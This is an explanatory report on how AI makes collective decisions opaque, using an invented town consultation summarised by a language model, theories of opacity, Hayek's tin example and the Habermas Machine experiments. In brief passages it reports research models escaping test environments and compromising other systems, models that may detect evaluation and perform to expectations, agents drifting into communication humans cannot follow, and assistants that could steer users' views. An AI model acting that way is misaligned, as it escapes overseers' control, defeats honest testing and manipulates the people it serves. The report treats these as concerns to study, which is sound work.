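# How AI can make collective decisions opaque, and what awareness and control people keep

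## What makes a collective decision opaque to the people in it?

A collective decision is an outcome that binds or affects a group and results from the choices or opinions of many people, whether they vote, trade, work in an administration or simply come to share a view. Its participants are everyone who contributes to it, carries it out or has to live with it. Few of them have ever seen the whole process. Some of the largest such processes, including price systems, are emergent orders, which are regular patterns that many people's actions produce without anyone having designed them. AI now plays a part in many collective decisions. Officials use large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that respond to text with text, to sort messages from citizens, and citizens use them to write those messages. This has made opacity a more important problem. A process is opaque to a person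 who does not know, or cannot come to know, how it works.

### A town budget

In an invented example, a town has to save £2 million, and its council asks residents about three options: closing a branch library, ending the evening buses, or charging for parking in the centre. Two thousand residents send comments in their own words. Nobody at the town hall has time to read them all, so an official feeds them to a large language model that the council rents from a software company. The model sorts the comments by theme and produces a four-page summary with a count beside each theme. The official checks the summary against fifty comments picked at random, finds it fair and passes it on. Nine councillors read it and vote six to three to end the evening buses.

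One of the comments came from a hospital cleaner whose shift ends at eleven at night. Her view of the process stops when she presses "send". She cannot see the other 1,999 comments, and unless the council has told her, she does not know that a model will sort them. The official sees further. She has the comments, her own instruction to the model and the summary, but she cannot see how the comments became the summary, and she has read only fifty of them. If twenty residents wrote about night shifts, there is about a 60 per cent chance that her sample contains none of their comments, so a summary without night workers could easily look fair to her. (Her check is a small case of human oversight, the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it.)

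The councillors see less than the official does, because they have only four pages, which don't show what was left out. The software company's engineers know how they set up the product, but they could not explain why the cleaner's comment went under "transport, general" rather than under a heading about work. After the vote, nobody can be sure whether a different summary would have saved the buses, since six councillors may already have made up their minds.

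The town has real counterparts. The UK government's May 2025 release *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* announced that a government tool, Consult, had helped sort public responses to a Scottish Government consultation, which drew about 2,000. Another UK government release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, gives the tool's F1 scores, a common measure of agreement. F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the tool's theme labels that human reviewers also chose and R is the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool found. F1 is 1 when the tool and the reviewers agree completely. Consult scored 0.76 on the Scottish responses and 0.79 and 0.82 on a call for views by the Independent Water Commission. Human reviewers scored 0.74 when compared with each other.

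The tool therefore agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other, and hand-sorting was not exact either. But this score averages over many labels, so the cleaner could not learn from it what happened to her comment. Errors may also affect some comments more than others. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that language models' summaries of public deliberation tend to under-represent minority stances. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes another weakness, known as "lost in the middle", in which how well a model uses information depends on where it appears in a long input. A comment's place in the pile might then affect its chance of reaching the council, and neither a resident nor a councillor could tell this from the summary alone.

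### Opaque to whom?

The cleaner, the official and the engineer face the same process but are ignorant of different parts of it. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys accounts for this by defining opacity relative to a person. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to believe the result. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements. He had in mind computer simulations, whose calculations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them.

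Under the definition, whether a process is opaque depends on the person, the time, and what counts as relevant. Time matters because the official could read all 2,000 comments by the end of the month, but the vote is on Thursday. Relevance can vary between people. Humphreys's example is a step in a mathematical proof, which one reader needs as part of the justification and another finds too trivial to mention. In the town, the make of the computer is not relevant, but the wording of the instruction to the model plainly is, since "list the main concerns" and "list every concern" would produce different summaries.

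Humphreys also compares computation with large scientific projects, in which groups divide the work and no one person understands all of it. He holds that the opacity of computation has very different sources. If ten clerks had sorted the comments by hand, no single clerk could have accounted for the whole summary either, but a councillor could have found the clerk who handled the cleaner's comment and asked about it.

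Writers disagree about how much that difference matters. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser 2026) treats a decision as opaque when the person responsible for it cannot survey the steps from input to output in good time. Schliesser writes that neither users nor engineers can survey a language model's steps while it runs, and perhaps not always afterwards. Yet he thinks these systems intensify an old problem of government rather than create a new kind. Kenny Easwaran, a reader of the essay, remarked that relying on a language model is much like relying on a human expert, and Schliesser agreed. Another reader, D. S. Battistoli, objected that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy did what it did, while no auditor can trace how a language model arrived at an output. Schliesser did not rule out that the internal steps may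 become easier to audit, but for now the objection has force. A clerk's explanation may be self-serving, but the clerk was there and can be cross-examined. A language model can also give a fluent explanation, but as Schliesser notes, it has no clear access to its own internal workings, so there is little reason to take its answer as a record of what happened.

People who ask why a decision was made often want reasons rather than an account of its mechanism. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) gives the example of a bank that rejects a credit card application, where the applicant wants reasons and not only causes. The paper draws on Durán and Formanek's variant of Humphreys's definition, on which a process is opaque to someone who cannot survey all the steps of its *justification*. By this standard the town's decision looks less opaque, because the council can give the cleaner a reason: the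 town had to save money, and few residents spoke up for the evening buses. But the second half of that reason rests on the summary, and the council cannot vouch for the summary without knowing what the model left out. Whether the vote may still bind her is a question of legitimacy, the right of a decision-maker to make decisions that bind others.

### Sources and degrees

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in the algorithms that filter spam, rank search results and score borrowers. First, companies and states keep how the algorithms work secret. Second, most people lack the technical skill to understand what they are shown. Third, machine learning, which extracts patterns from data, is hard to follow at the scale that makes it useful.

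All three are present in the town. The software company keeps its training data secret, and the council has not published the official's instruction. The company did hand over a technical description, but no councillor understands it well enough to use it. The model computes each word of the summary from billions of numbers that no engineer set by hand. Even if the council published its instruction and hired someone to explain the technical description, people still wouldn't know why the model put the cleaner's comment where it did.

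Like a town's supplier, the companies that build the most advanced AI models can be secretive. The security researcher Thorsten Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in *Science*, that these companies keep much of what one would need to know about their models internal, including pre-release test results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Nobody outside those companies could have discovered or verified these incidents.

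Accounts differ on whether Burrell's last source of opacity depends on the observer. Humphreys defines essential opacity relative to the observer's nature, which suggests that a cleverer or faster observer might understand the process. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the observer's limitations at all. If Alvarado is right, training the official would be the wrong remedy even in principle. The dispute changes little for the town, since no available observer can follow the model anyway, but it is a reason not to assume that education can cure all opacity.

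Unlike Burrell, who sorts opacity by cause, Müller sorts it by degree. In *shallow* opacity, the people affected do not know how a system reached its output, but the institution that uses it knows or could find out. This is a matter of power, and the institution could end it by disclosing how the output was reached. The council's silence about its instruction is an example. In *standard* or "black box" opacity, the analysts do not know either, as with the engineers and the cleaner's comment. In *deep* opacity, the analysts cannot know, however hard they try. Müller's distinction between standard and deep opacity is not entirely consistent. He describes the black box as limiting what experts can find out even after research, but then introduces deep opacity as the kind that experts, unlike in the earlier cases, cannot overcome.

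His argument for deep opacity is clearer than the label because it concerns data more than models. Suppose the cleaner asks whether anyone could identify her from the file of comments. The official has removed the names, but her comment mentions a hospital, a finishing time and a bus stop. Someone might combine it with another dataset or apply a method that does not exist yet. Analysts can establish what a particular method reveals in a particular dataset, but not what every future method will reveal. Nobody can therefore honestly promise her anonymity, and nobody could have told her what she was consenting to when she sent the comment.

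Burrell's and Müller's schemes overlap only partly. Secrecy, on Burrell's list, produces what Müller calls shallow opacity, and the nature of machine learning produces standard opacity. Lack of skill, also on Burrell's list, fits Müller's scheme badly because nobody has decided to keep the councillors ignorant. Burrell's list also doesn't cover what future analysts might extract from old data.

### Three trends

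In June 2026 *Science* published an editorial by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) quotes their warning that without sustained effort people may come to depend on systems they can "neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they think partial understanding is worth having because it helps people catch risks before these become too embedded to undo. They do not ask that anyone understand every parameter. They think three trends are eroding the partial understanding people can have.

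AI systems now help to build and judge other AI systems. The results stay visible, but the mechanisms behind them become harder to explain, which TechRadar calls operational opacity. Suppose the software company in the town example had one model write practice comments and another grade the practice summaries. Its engineers would know less about the product than if they had done both jobs themselves. Horvitz and West also worry that a model may come to detect when it is being evaluated and produce what the evaluators expect. A successful trial run would then be weak evidence of how the model would perform in the real consultation.

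The British government already uses a form of AI judging AI. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* describes the department's Consultation Analysis Tool, which has several language models classify each response and attaches a theme only if a majority of them agree. People review the list of themes beforehand. The Alan Turing Institute reported that the tool was systematically less accurate for some demographic groups, so the vote among models did not remove that difference. But people found the difference by measuring it, without needing to follow the models' inner steps.

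The second trend is that AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little human direction, increasingly interact with one another. Horvitz and West fear that these exchanges will drift away from language people can follow, and they call the result interactional opacity. *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) reports a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council in Wales, which risks clouding important issues. Those emails are in ordinary language and each comes from a person, so they are only a modest step toward what the editorial describes. But if half of the invented town's residents had an assistant draft their comments, and the council's model then condensed the drafts, AI would have done much of the writing and most of the reading. The official could no longer tell whether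 an indignant comment was long because the resident felt strongly or because the assistant usually writes that much.

Last, AI systems that stay with people for long periods may come to model them better than people understand the systems. Horvitz and West say such systems can pick up on fear, uncertainty and the need to belong, among other things. The cleaner's assistant might have learned over two years that she dreads the walk home, and might draft her comment around crime when her own first thought was the cost of a taxi. She would find the draft persuasive and send it. The assistant's model of her would then have shaped what the council heard, without her having a comparable understanding of the assistant.

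The editorial warns about where current trends could lead, and those trends will affect some decisions more than others. Its least technical concern may be the most relevant to the town, which is that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". After five budgets without a complaint, a councillor who asks how the official produced the summary will seem to be holding up the meeting.

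### Beliefs and influence

The assistant's draft also raises a problem beyond opacity, because it affects the cleaner's own opinion. *Epistemic agency* is a person's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. *Political agency* is a person's ability to influence the decisions that bind them. *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (Coeckelbergh, 2022) argues that political agency in a democracy depends on epistemic agency. Democratic theories differ in how much they ask of citizens, from a vote every few years to constant deliberation, but all of them assume that citizens have some control over the political beliefs they act on. Someone whom an authoritarian regime has brainwashed can still vote, but her vote expresses the regime's control over her beliefs, and Coeckelbergh concludes that she lacks political agency too. Manipulation also weakens both kinds of agency, though less completely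 than brainwashing.

He says cautiously that political agency "seems to rely on" epistemic agency, and his argument is conceptual. It also depends on counting only influence that carries a person's own judgement. A manipulated voter still affects the result, because her vote counts as much as any other, but she has no influence in this sense. This standard seems right, but it means that turnout figures or numbers of comments cannot show whether people still have political agency. Epistemic agency doesn't guarantee political agency either. The cleaner may have thought very carefully about the buses and still had no influence, because the summary omitted her.

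Coeckelbergh's later paper *AI and Epistemic Agency* (2025) examines how AI could make it harder for people to change their minds. His example is Claire, who grew up among racists, came to share their belief and later learns that it has no scientific basis. Someone may use AI to target her with propaganda. Recommendation systems may, without anyone intending it, show her only people who share the belief. Or AI may keep offering her correlations, say between skin colour and success in her society, when she needs to know about causes. Claire remains free in principle to drop the belief, but doing so becomes harder, much as a shop's layout can steer customers without forbidding them anything.

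The last of these mechanisms affects the councillors as well as the residents. A line such as "61 per cent oppose parking charges" is easier to take in and quote than the cleaner's reason for wanting a bus at eleven. A councillor who sees only the percentage has less information to use in reconsidering an opinion.

None of this requires people to understand how a language model works. The cleaner can form her own view of the buses as long as she knows enough about where her information comes from, and where her comment goes, to decide how far to rely on either.

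### Four things to be aware of

People who discuss "transparency" often conflate several things that a participant might know. The table separates four of them. These categories are this report's own, and later sections use them.

| What a participant may be aware of | In the invented town |
|---|---|
| That a system is in use | The comment form mentions that a language model will sort the replies |
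| How it works in general | The cleaner knows that such models condense text and can drop rare points |
| What effect it has | Someone compares the summary with all 2,000 comments and finds the night workers missing |
| Who can change it | The cleaner knows who wrote the instruction and who can order a new summary |

A participant can have any one of these without the others. Lebanon, New Hampshire, posts a list of every AI tool it uses, according to WSFL-TV's *Local governments expand AI use while navigating transparency concerns*, while San Jose reviews each year how its algorithms affect residents. A reader of Lebanon's list learns that the city uses a tool, but may not learn how it affects anyone. Conversely, night workers might notice that the council's papers no longer mention them without suspecting that a model was involved.

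Most people can gain a modest understanding of how a system works in general. This pattern knowledge means knowing the kind of result a system produces, and on what principle, without being able to predict or explain each result. It would give the cleaner a reason to ask whether the model had dropped her comment, though it would not tell her that it had.

Awareness of effects usually takes more work, because it needs a comparison. Someone has to read the comments that the summary replaced, or rerun the consultation's data with a different instruction, and a single resident has access to neither. People can also have this kind of awareness under standard opacity, as the Alan Turing Institute's finding about the transport tool illustrates.

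People can know who is able to change a system without being able to change it themselves. In the town, the official can reword the instruction, and the councillors can set the summary aside and read the comments. The company can replace the model, and one reader of Schliesser's essay, who works in operations research, warned that such changes can alter results without notice to users. The cleaner can do none of this herself, but she can ask for a change if she knows whom to write to.

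## Did people ever see how their collective decisions were made?

The cleaner would have seen very little of how the council decided about her bus even if the council had never rented a language model. Social theorists have doubted since at least the eighteenth century that people could follow the decisions that bound them, though complaints about AI often assume they once could. The theorists' examples help separate what AI changes from what was always true.

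### Results that nobody designed

In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson argued that nations "stumble upon" their institutions, which are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In his account, the first man to claim a field and leave it to his heirs did not realise he was laying the foundation of civil law. Nor did the first man to follow a leader realise he was setting an example of permanent subordination, which greedy men would later use to take his possessions. Ferguson did not think unplanned order was always good for the people in it.

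He also warned against assuming that ancient lawgivers had planned their states. He thought the governments of Rome and Sparta probably grew out of their people's situation and character, and that later generations imagined a designer because that is the simplest way to explain how a state began. If he was right, people have long been wrong about both how their institutions worked and whether anyone was in charge.

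The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea precise in a model published in 1971. Two groups of people live on a grid with some empty squares. Each person is content if about a third of their neighbours belong to their own group, and anyone who is not content moves to an empty square. Everyone would be happy in a mixed neighbourhood, but each move changes the mix in both the old and the new neighbourhood, which can make other people discontented, so they move too. The groups end up in separate blocks. In a common computer version, people who want at least 30 per cent of their neighbours to be from their own group end up with about 70 per cent.

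A resident of such a town can see the segregation but not its cause, and she would probably conclude that her neighbours wanted it. (Real cities are a different matter, since governments and lenders have also segregated people on purpose. Schelling's model proves only that strong prejudice isn't necessary.)

### What a buyer of tin knows

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that ignorance of this kind can be harmless and even useful. According to Hayek, if somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin disappears, the users of tin don't need to know which has happened, only that they should use less. He gave no figures, but suppose that three firms buy all the tin there is, 100 tonnes a month at £20,000 a tonne.

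| Buyer | Tonnes a month | Tonnes it could save | Saving pays once tin costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannery | 60 | 12 | £22,000 |
| Solder maker | 25 | 8 | £24,000 |
| Pewter workshop | 15 | 10 | £27,000 |

A mine floods and supply falls to 80 tonnes. At £20,000 the firms still want 100, so they bid against one another. Once the price passes £22,000, the cannery switches some of its cans to another material, and demand falls to 88. Once it passes £24,000, the solder maker changes its alloy, and demand falls to 80, matching supply, so the bidding stops. The pewter workshop pays more but carries on as usual.

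Now suppose the mine never flooded, but a battery factory willing to pay £30,000 a tonne started buying 20 tonnes a month. The three firms again have to give up 20 tonnes, so the price rises to the same level, and the cannery and the solder maker make the same changes.

Each firm knows the price and its own row of the table, but nobody has the whole table. A firm can also tell from the price that somebody else would pay about that much for the next tonne. Hayek grants that a single mind with all the information could in principle work out the same answer, but the information never comes together in one mind. He wrote that the people guided by prices "usually do not know why they are made to do what they do".

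Hayek's argument holds for day-to-day economising, but the cause of a price change matters more than he allowed. A cannery considering new machinery would want to know whether the closed mine will reopen in the spring, and it can't learn that from the current price.

The cannery's manager is therefore in a strange position by the standards of the previous section. She knows that a market exists and roughly how it works, but she sees hardly any of its effects beyond her own costs, and she can't ask anyone to change the price. Yet her response always counts, which the cleaner's comment was not guaranteed to do. When she buys less, demand falls by that amount, whether or not anyone has heard her reasons.

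### A court that votes in the open

Markets might be a special case, since nobody expects to see how a price is set. A court with several judges seems more open, because the judges can publish all their votes and reasons. Even there, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found a difficulty, which the philosopher Philip Pettit later generalised as the *discursive dilemma*.

A supplier sues a shopkeeper for breach of contract. The shopkeeper is liable only if the two had a valid contract and he broke it. Three judges hear the case.

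| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break its terms? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly from their own answers. Two of the three accept that the contract was valid, and two accept that the shopkeeper broke its terms, but only one accepts both and finds him liable. The shopkeeper therefore wins if the court votes on the verdict, but loses if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them.

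If every judge answered both premises by tossing a coin, this result would occur in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9 per cent of cases. The problem isn't limited to majority voting. In 2002 Pettit and Christian List proved that, for connected questions like these, no procedure can accept any consistent set of opinions from the members, treat the members equally, settle every question by the same rule using only the answers to that question, and always give the group complete and consistent views.

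A spectator in the gallery could know every relevant fact about the case, so the process need not be opaque to her. But suppose the court votes directly on the verdict, and the supplier asks why she lost. Any answer would have to deny either that the contract was valid or that the shopkeeper broke it, yet a majority of the judges accepts each of those claims. The court as a whole therefore has no reason to give the supplier. Courts can avoid this by deciding in advance to vote on the two questions separately and derive the verdict from the results, although whoever makes that choice may also be choosing the winner.

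Something similar could have happened in the town. Six councillors voted to end the evening buses, perhaps for six different reasons. If the council had voted on each reason separately, a majority might have rejected every one.

### Knowing the kind of result

Hayek thought that people can still know something about an order they cannot survey. In "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), he distinguished a full explanation of an event from an *explanation of the principle*, which sets out how events of that kind come about. An explanation of the principle allows a *pattern prediction*, which states the general features of a result but not its details. Together they give people what the previous section called pattern knowledge.

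In the tin example, suppose the government responds to the flood by capping the price at £20,000. The firms want 100 tonnes and the mines have 80. Anyone who understands how prices work can predict a shortage without seeing the table. But that knowledge alone isn't enough to predict which firm will go short, since that could depend on who telephones first.

Evolution was one of Hayek's own examples. Masala (2024) explains in *Algorithms and the Abuse of Reason* that Darwin's theory describes how species arise without identifying the particular circumstances that produced any one of them. The theory still has content because it rules things out. Hayek remarked that if horses began giving birth to winged young, biologists would have to think again. Masala also recounts an example from Hayek's 1974 Nobel lecture, in which someone who knew the physical and mental condition of every player in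 a ball game could make a general forecast but could not say who would score, when or how.

Pattern knowledge can also be wrong. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's method, describes two limits on it. People may lack the data to fill in a theory, or the theory may leave out so much that even complete data would not fully explain the outcome. Anyone who relies on pattern knowledge should therefore ask which outcomes it rules out. "A price cap below the market price will cause a shortage" rules out a good deal, while "Some firms will find this difficult" rules out so little that people learn almost nothing when it turns out to be true.

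This knowledge is modest but real, and it gives a participant some control over the conditions in which an order develops, much as a gardener has. But it depends on the principle staying the same.

### The case for treating AI as nothing new

If people already live with markets they can't survey and verdicts with no common reason behind them, AI's opacity may be nothing new. *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022) makes the fullest case for this. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues that markets and bureaucracies are artificial intelligences because people invented them to handle more information than one mind can. Markets, bureaucracies and AI all reduce the world to narrow inputs, whether prices, boxes on a form or digital data, and find patterns in them. This makes them powerful but also makes the sources of any one result hard to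 trace.

Danzig points out that people often accept not seeing how collective decisions are made. Almost everyone who tries to predict stock markets fails, and newspapers give inconsistent explanations of the previous day's prices. He adds that people would not need markets if they could predict them.

Danzig thinks that how much opacity people should accept depends on their role. *Users*, such as the driver of a car with an automatic gearbox, seldom need to know how the machine works. *Partners* have to combine a machine's output with considerations it doesn't take into account, so they need to know its strengths and weaknesses. *Overseers*, who design or regulate a system, need to understand it most fully and should distrust it. *Subjects* are the people a system assesses, often without their having chosen it, such as applicants for a driving licence. Danzig thinks they resent being misjudged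 more than they resent not understanding the system.

The town official was a partner, though a poorly informed one, and the cleaner was a subject. But Danzig's account of resentment doesn't fit her well, because it describes someone who receives a decision she can recognise as wrong. The cleaner received nothing and may never learn that there was anything to resent.

Danzig advises controlling AI systems less like equipment and more like junior officials. An organisation trains and tests its staff before it gives them work, but it also puts them on probation, audits them, and widens or withdraws their authority depending on how they perform. A single test before release is not enough for a system that changes and meets situations nobody foresaw. Danzig expects regulation to follow public disasters, as it did in finance. The United States created its Securities and Exchange Commission after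 the crash of 1929, and new rules followed the crisis of 2008, which many people blamed partly on opaque mortgage derivatives.

Danzig wrote in January 2022 that insight into causes was still exclusively human, which is no longer a safe way to tell machines from people. His comparison doesn't depend on that claim, since a system that reasons about causes can be just as hard to follow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* reaches a similar view through a different argument. It describes markets, bureaucracies, democracy and language models as ways of compressing a complicated society into summaries that people can act on, and all such summaries leave something out.

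Danzig's history is good evidence that people can get used to opaque systems, but weaker evidence that those systems served them well. He quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who called the birth of the market system an "agony" that lasted from the thirteenth century well into the nineteenth. Danzig also notes that controls on markets and bureaucracies developed over centuries, and that we will have much less time to develop them for AI.

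### Where the comparison weakens

Nobody owns the process that sets the price of tin. A government can cap the price and a large buyer can push it up, but the cannery's manager can rely on supply and demand to work the same way from one day to the next. The town's software company can change its model overnight, so pattern knowledge can go out of date. The cleaner may have learned correctly that language models tend to drop rare points, but an update could then make this problem much better or much worse.

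An owner can help participants, because the cleaner, unlike the solder maker, has someone to complain to. Bureaucracies also have people in charge, so having an owner distinguishes AI from markets more than from government. The distinction also doesn't hold equally for all AI, because interacting AI agents can settle on conventions that none of their owners chose.

But directing people is harder than directing software. Ferguson observed that people who make their own plans will oppose anyone who makes plans for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* quotes a related passage from Adam Smith about a planner who imagines he can arrange people like chess pieces and forgets that each piece moves by itself. A clerk whose manager told her to leave out every complaint about buses might refuse, or ring the local newspaper. Whether a model would refuse depends largely on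 how the company trained it.

AI also differs from a market in how it gets information from people. Hayek held that knowledge of particular circumstances, such as a machine standing idle or a ship sailing half empty, is useful only if the person who has it makes the decision or actively cooperates in it. Danzig writes that markets get their information by seduction, bureaucracies by command, and machines by scavenging. A company can train a model on text whose writers never agreed to contribute, and the text may be years old. The Knight First Amendment Institute's paper notes that companies update the largest language models only at long intervals because training is expensive, but can update the models that choose advertisements and social media posts much more often.

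The official in the town gave the model that month's comments, so its information was current. But the model's omissions had no consequences for the people who could correct them. A tin seller who overlooks the solder maker loses a sale and so has a reason to look again. When the summary left out the night workers, neither the company nor the official lost anything. The same paper gives a reason to expect such omissions. Training a statistical model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations, and the model's output may not show when a situation is rare.

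Finally, a tin buyer who dislikes one seller's terms can try another, but the cleaner has only one council. People faced such monopolies before AI, for example when applying for a driving licence, but AI would make the problem worse if it removed alternatives that still existed. Danzig thinks modern societies are more resilient because they have both markets and bureaucracies, and can use one where the other does badly. If the council, the bus company and the ombudsman all rented the same model, a resident who went from one to another might meet the same omission each time. This danger comes from relying on a few suppliers rather than from the nature of AI, and a society could avoid it by keeping several.

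### Could AI replace the market?

Danzig also asks why markets should last if machines can take in more data than buyers and sellers collectively can. Masala traces this question to the Polish economist Oskar Lange, who argued in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. By the 1960s Lange thought that a computer could solve the equations for those prices in less than a second, and he described the market as a "computing device of the preelectronic age". In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have fundamentally changed the terms of Hayek's argument.

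If Lange was right, at least one participant, the planner, could in principle see the whole table of tin buyers. Masala argues that faster computers do not help, because some of the information is tacit and some does not exist yet. The owner of the pewter workshop may not know that £27,000 is her limit until the price reaches it and she has to decide. She might find that customers will pay more for pewter, or think of a cheaper alloy that would not have occurred to her otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article similarly argues that exchange continuously creates prices, so there is no preexisting correct price for a planner to collect.

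The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion from a different premise in *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024). He says that AI could not have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency in 2008, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation, because it lacked adequate data, not because the outcomes were random. His main evidence, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), is a 2017 contest in which 160 teams used machine learning and years of unusually rich data to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents. By Sunstein's account, their models did "only slightly better" than chance. The contest tested older methods, but better ones still cannot recover facts that nobody recorded.

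The two arguments differ in strength. Sunstein concedes that an AI which knew "everything about everything" might predict even very complex events. He also accepts that AI can already forecast some things better than people and may give accurate ranges of probability that narrow over time. The limit he describes is therefore practical and could change. Masala's limit would be permanent, because no survey can collect a decision that nobody has made. But he overstates his case when he writes that an algorithm could never predict how a group of people will interact. Hayek's own pattern predictions do that in general terms, and AI could make them too. Masala also claims, without much support, that machines can never feel the wonder that leads people to ask new questions, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

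Both argue that a central authority with AI would still know too little to plan an economy well. Even if they are right, this protects participants less than it seems to, because an authority can give orders without knowing enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Soviet planners made decisions by checking prices on international markets, so they relied on knowledge their own system could not produce, and people still had to follow their orders. In the same way, a council can act on a summary that leaves out the night workers.

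### People who cannot leave

Hayek's tin buyers can manage without knowing why the price changed because they can refuse to buy. Many people in a market have no such choice. Suppose another mine closes, the price of tin passes £27,000, and the pewter workshop drops a line of goods and dismisses a caster who has worked there for twenty years. He did not buy the tin or see its price, and if there is no other foundry nearby, he cannot take his skill elsewhere. To decide whether to wait or retrain, he needs to know whether the cause is a flood that will end by spring or a battery factory that will still be buying tin in ten years, and he cannot learn this from the price.

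Markets also neglect people with little money, even those who can see clearly how markets work. The Jordan Times' *The algorithm society and its discontents*, a column by the economist Brad DeLong, says that in practice markets serve the demands of the rich, and only for things that have a price. A private company would not have run the cleaner's bus at eleven if the few passengers could not cover its cost. The council ran it because enough councillors had once thought it should, whatever the fares brought in. The public decision served the cleaner better, provided that somebody with a vote knew about her.

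## What can participants check when AI merges their opinions?

The councillors could learn about the cleaner only from a summary she never saw. Some newer systems show people the merged text and let them vote on it. Probably the best known is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to write statements that members of a divided group can accept. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the system with 5,734 people in the UK.

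### Inside the Habermas Machine

Suppose five people are discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16, one of the questions the researchers used. Each has five minutes to write a paragraph in private. Each member sees only her own paragraph, so she can't later compare the group's statement with the other four.

A language model drafts statements from the five paragraphs. A second model uses each member's paragraph to predict how she would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the five predicted rankings to choose a winner. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), the system holds four of these simulated elections, each with 16 drafts. The members therefore see 4 of the 64 drafts.

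Members have to take the simulated election almost entirely on trust, because they see neither the 60 losing drafts nor the votes that the second model simulated for them. Yet a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that this election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed. It would be easy to make part of it checkable. Members later rank the four finalists themselves, so the system could show each member its predicted ranking beside her real one. If the prediction put her favourite last, she would have reason to doubt the votes simulated for her on the other 60 drafts.

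Members can check the finalists more easily, since each can tell whether a statement misdescribes her own view. The system combines the members' real rankings by the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. A statement wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others. A further rule settles cases where the majorities form a loop, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Anyone who has the five rankings can redo the count.

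The members then criticise the winner, again in private. The system produces new statements from the criticisms, the original paragraphs and the first winner. The members rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the revised one. A member can see whether the text changed in the way she asked, but not whether her criticism caused the change, because another member may have made the same point. She also can't tell whether a change she dislikes came from another member or from the model.

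The designers, Tessler and colleagues, acknowledge in the follow-up that the flexibility that lets language models handle any opinion also makes them opaque and unpredictable, which can undermine the legitimacy of what they produce. They propose building fairness into the voting rule, which people can inspect, and monitoring the rest with tools that examine a model's inner workings. Such tools would be more useful to an expert auditor than to a member with fifteen minutes for each question.

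### What the experiments found

In the system's best-known result, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators by 56 per cent to 44. This result comes from one experiment with 439 people in 75 groups, not from all 5,734 participants. One person in each group acted as mediator, and was trained and promised a bonus for statements the group preferred. These mediators were not professionals, and their statements did not go through a round of criticism. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, though members still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length.

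Another 155 people from outside the groups rated the AI's statements as clearer and more informative than the human-written ones. But their ratings showed no statistically detectable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The members' preference for the AI's statements is therefore good evidence that people liked them, but weaker evidence that the AI represented the members more faithfully than a person would.

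The evidence that criticism mattered is stronger. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. People might favour whatever comes later, so the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms and then compare statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the criticisms. They ranked the statements from the version with the criticisms higher. Members could not have run this check on their own group, because it requires a second version of the system.

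Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much weight the statements gave each side, by converting the texts into numbers and placing them on a scale from agreement to disagreement. The minority side made up 29 per cent of each group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised after the criticisms, so the minority gained influence.

The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. It did not rise among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator.

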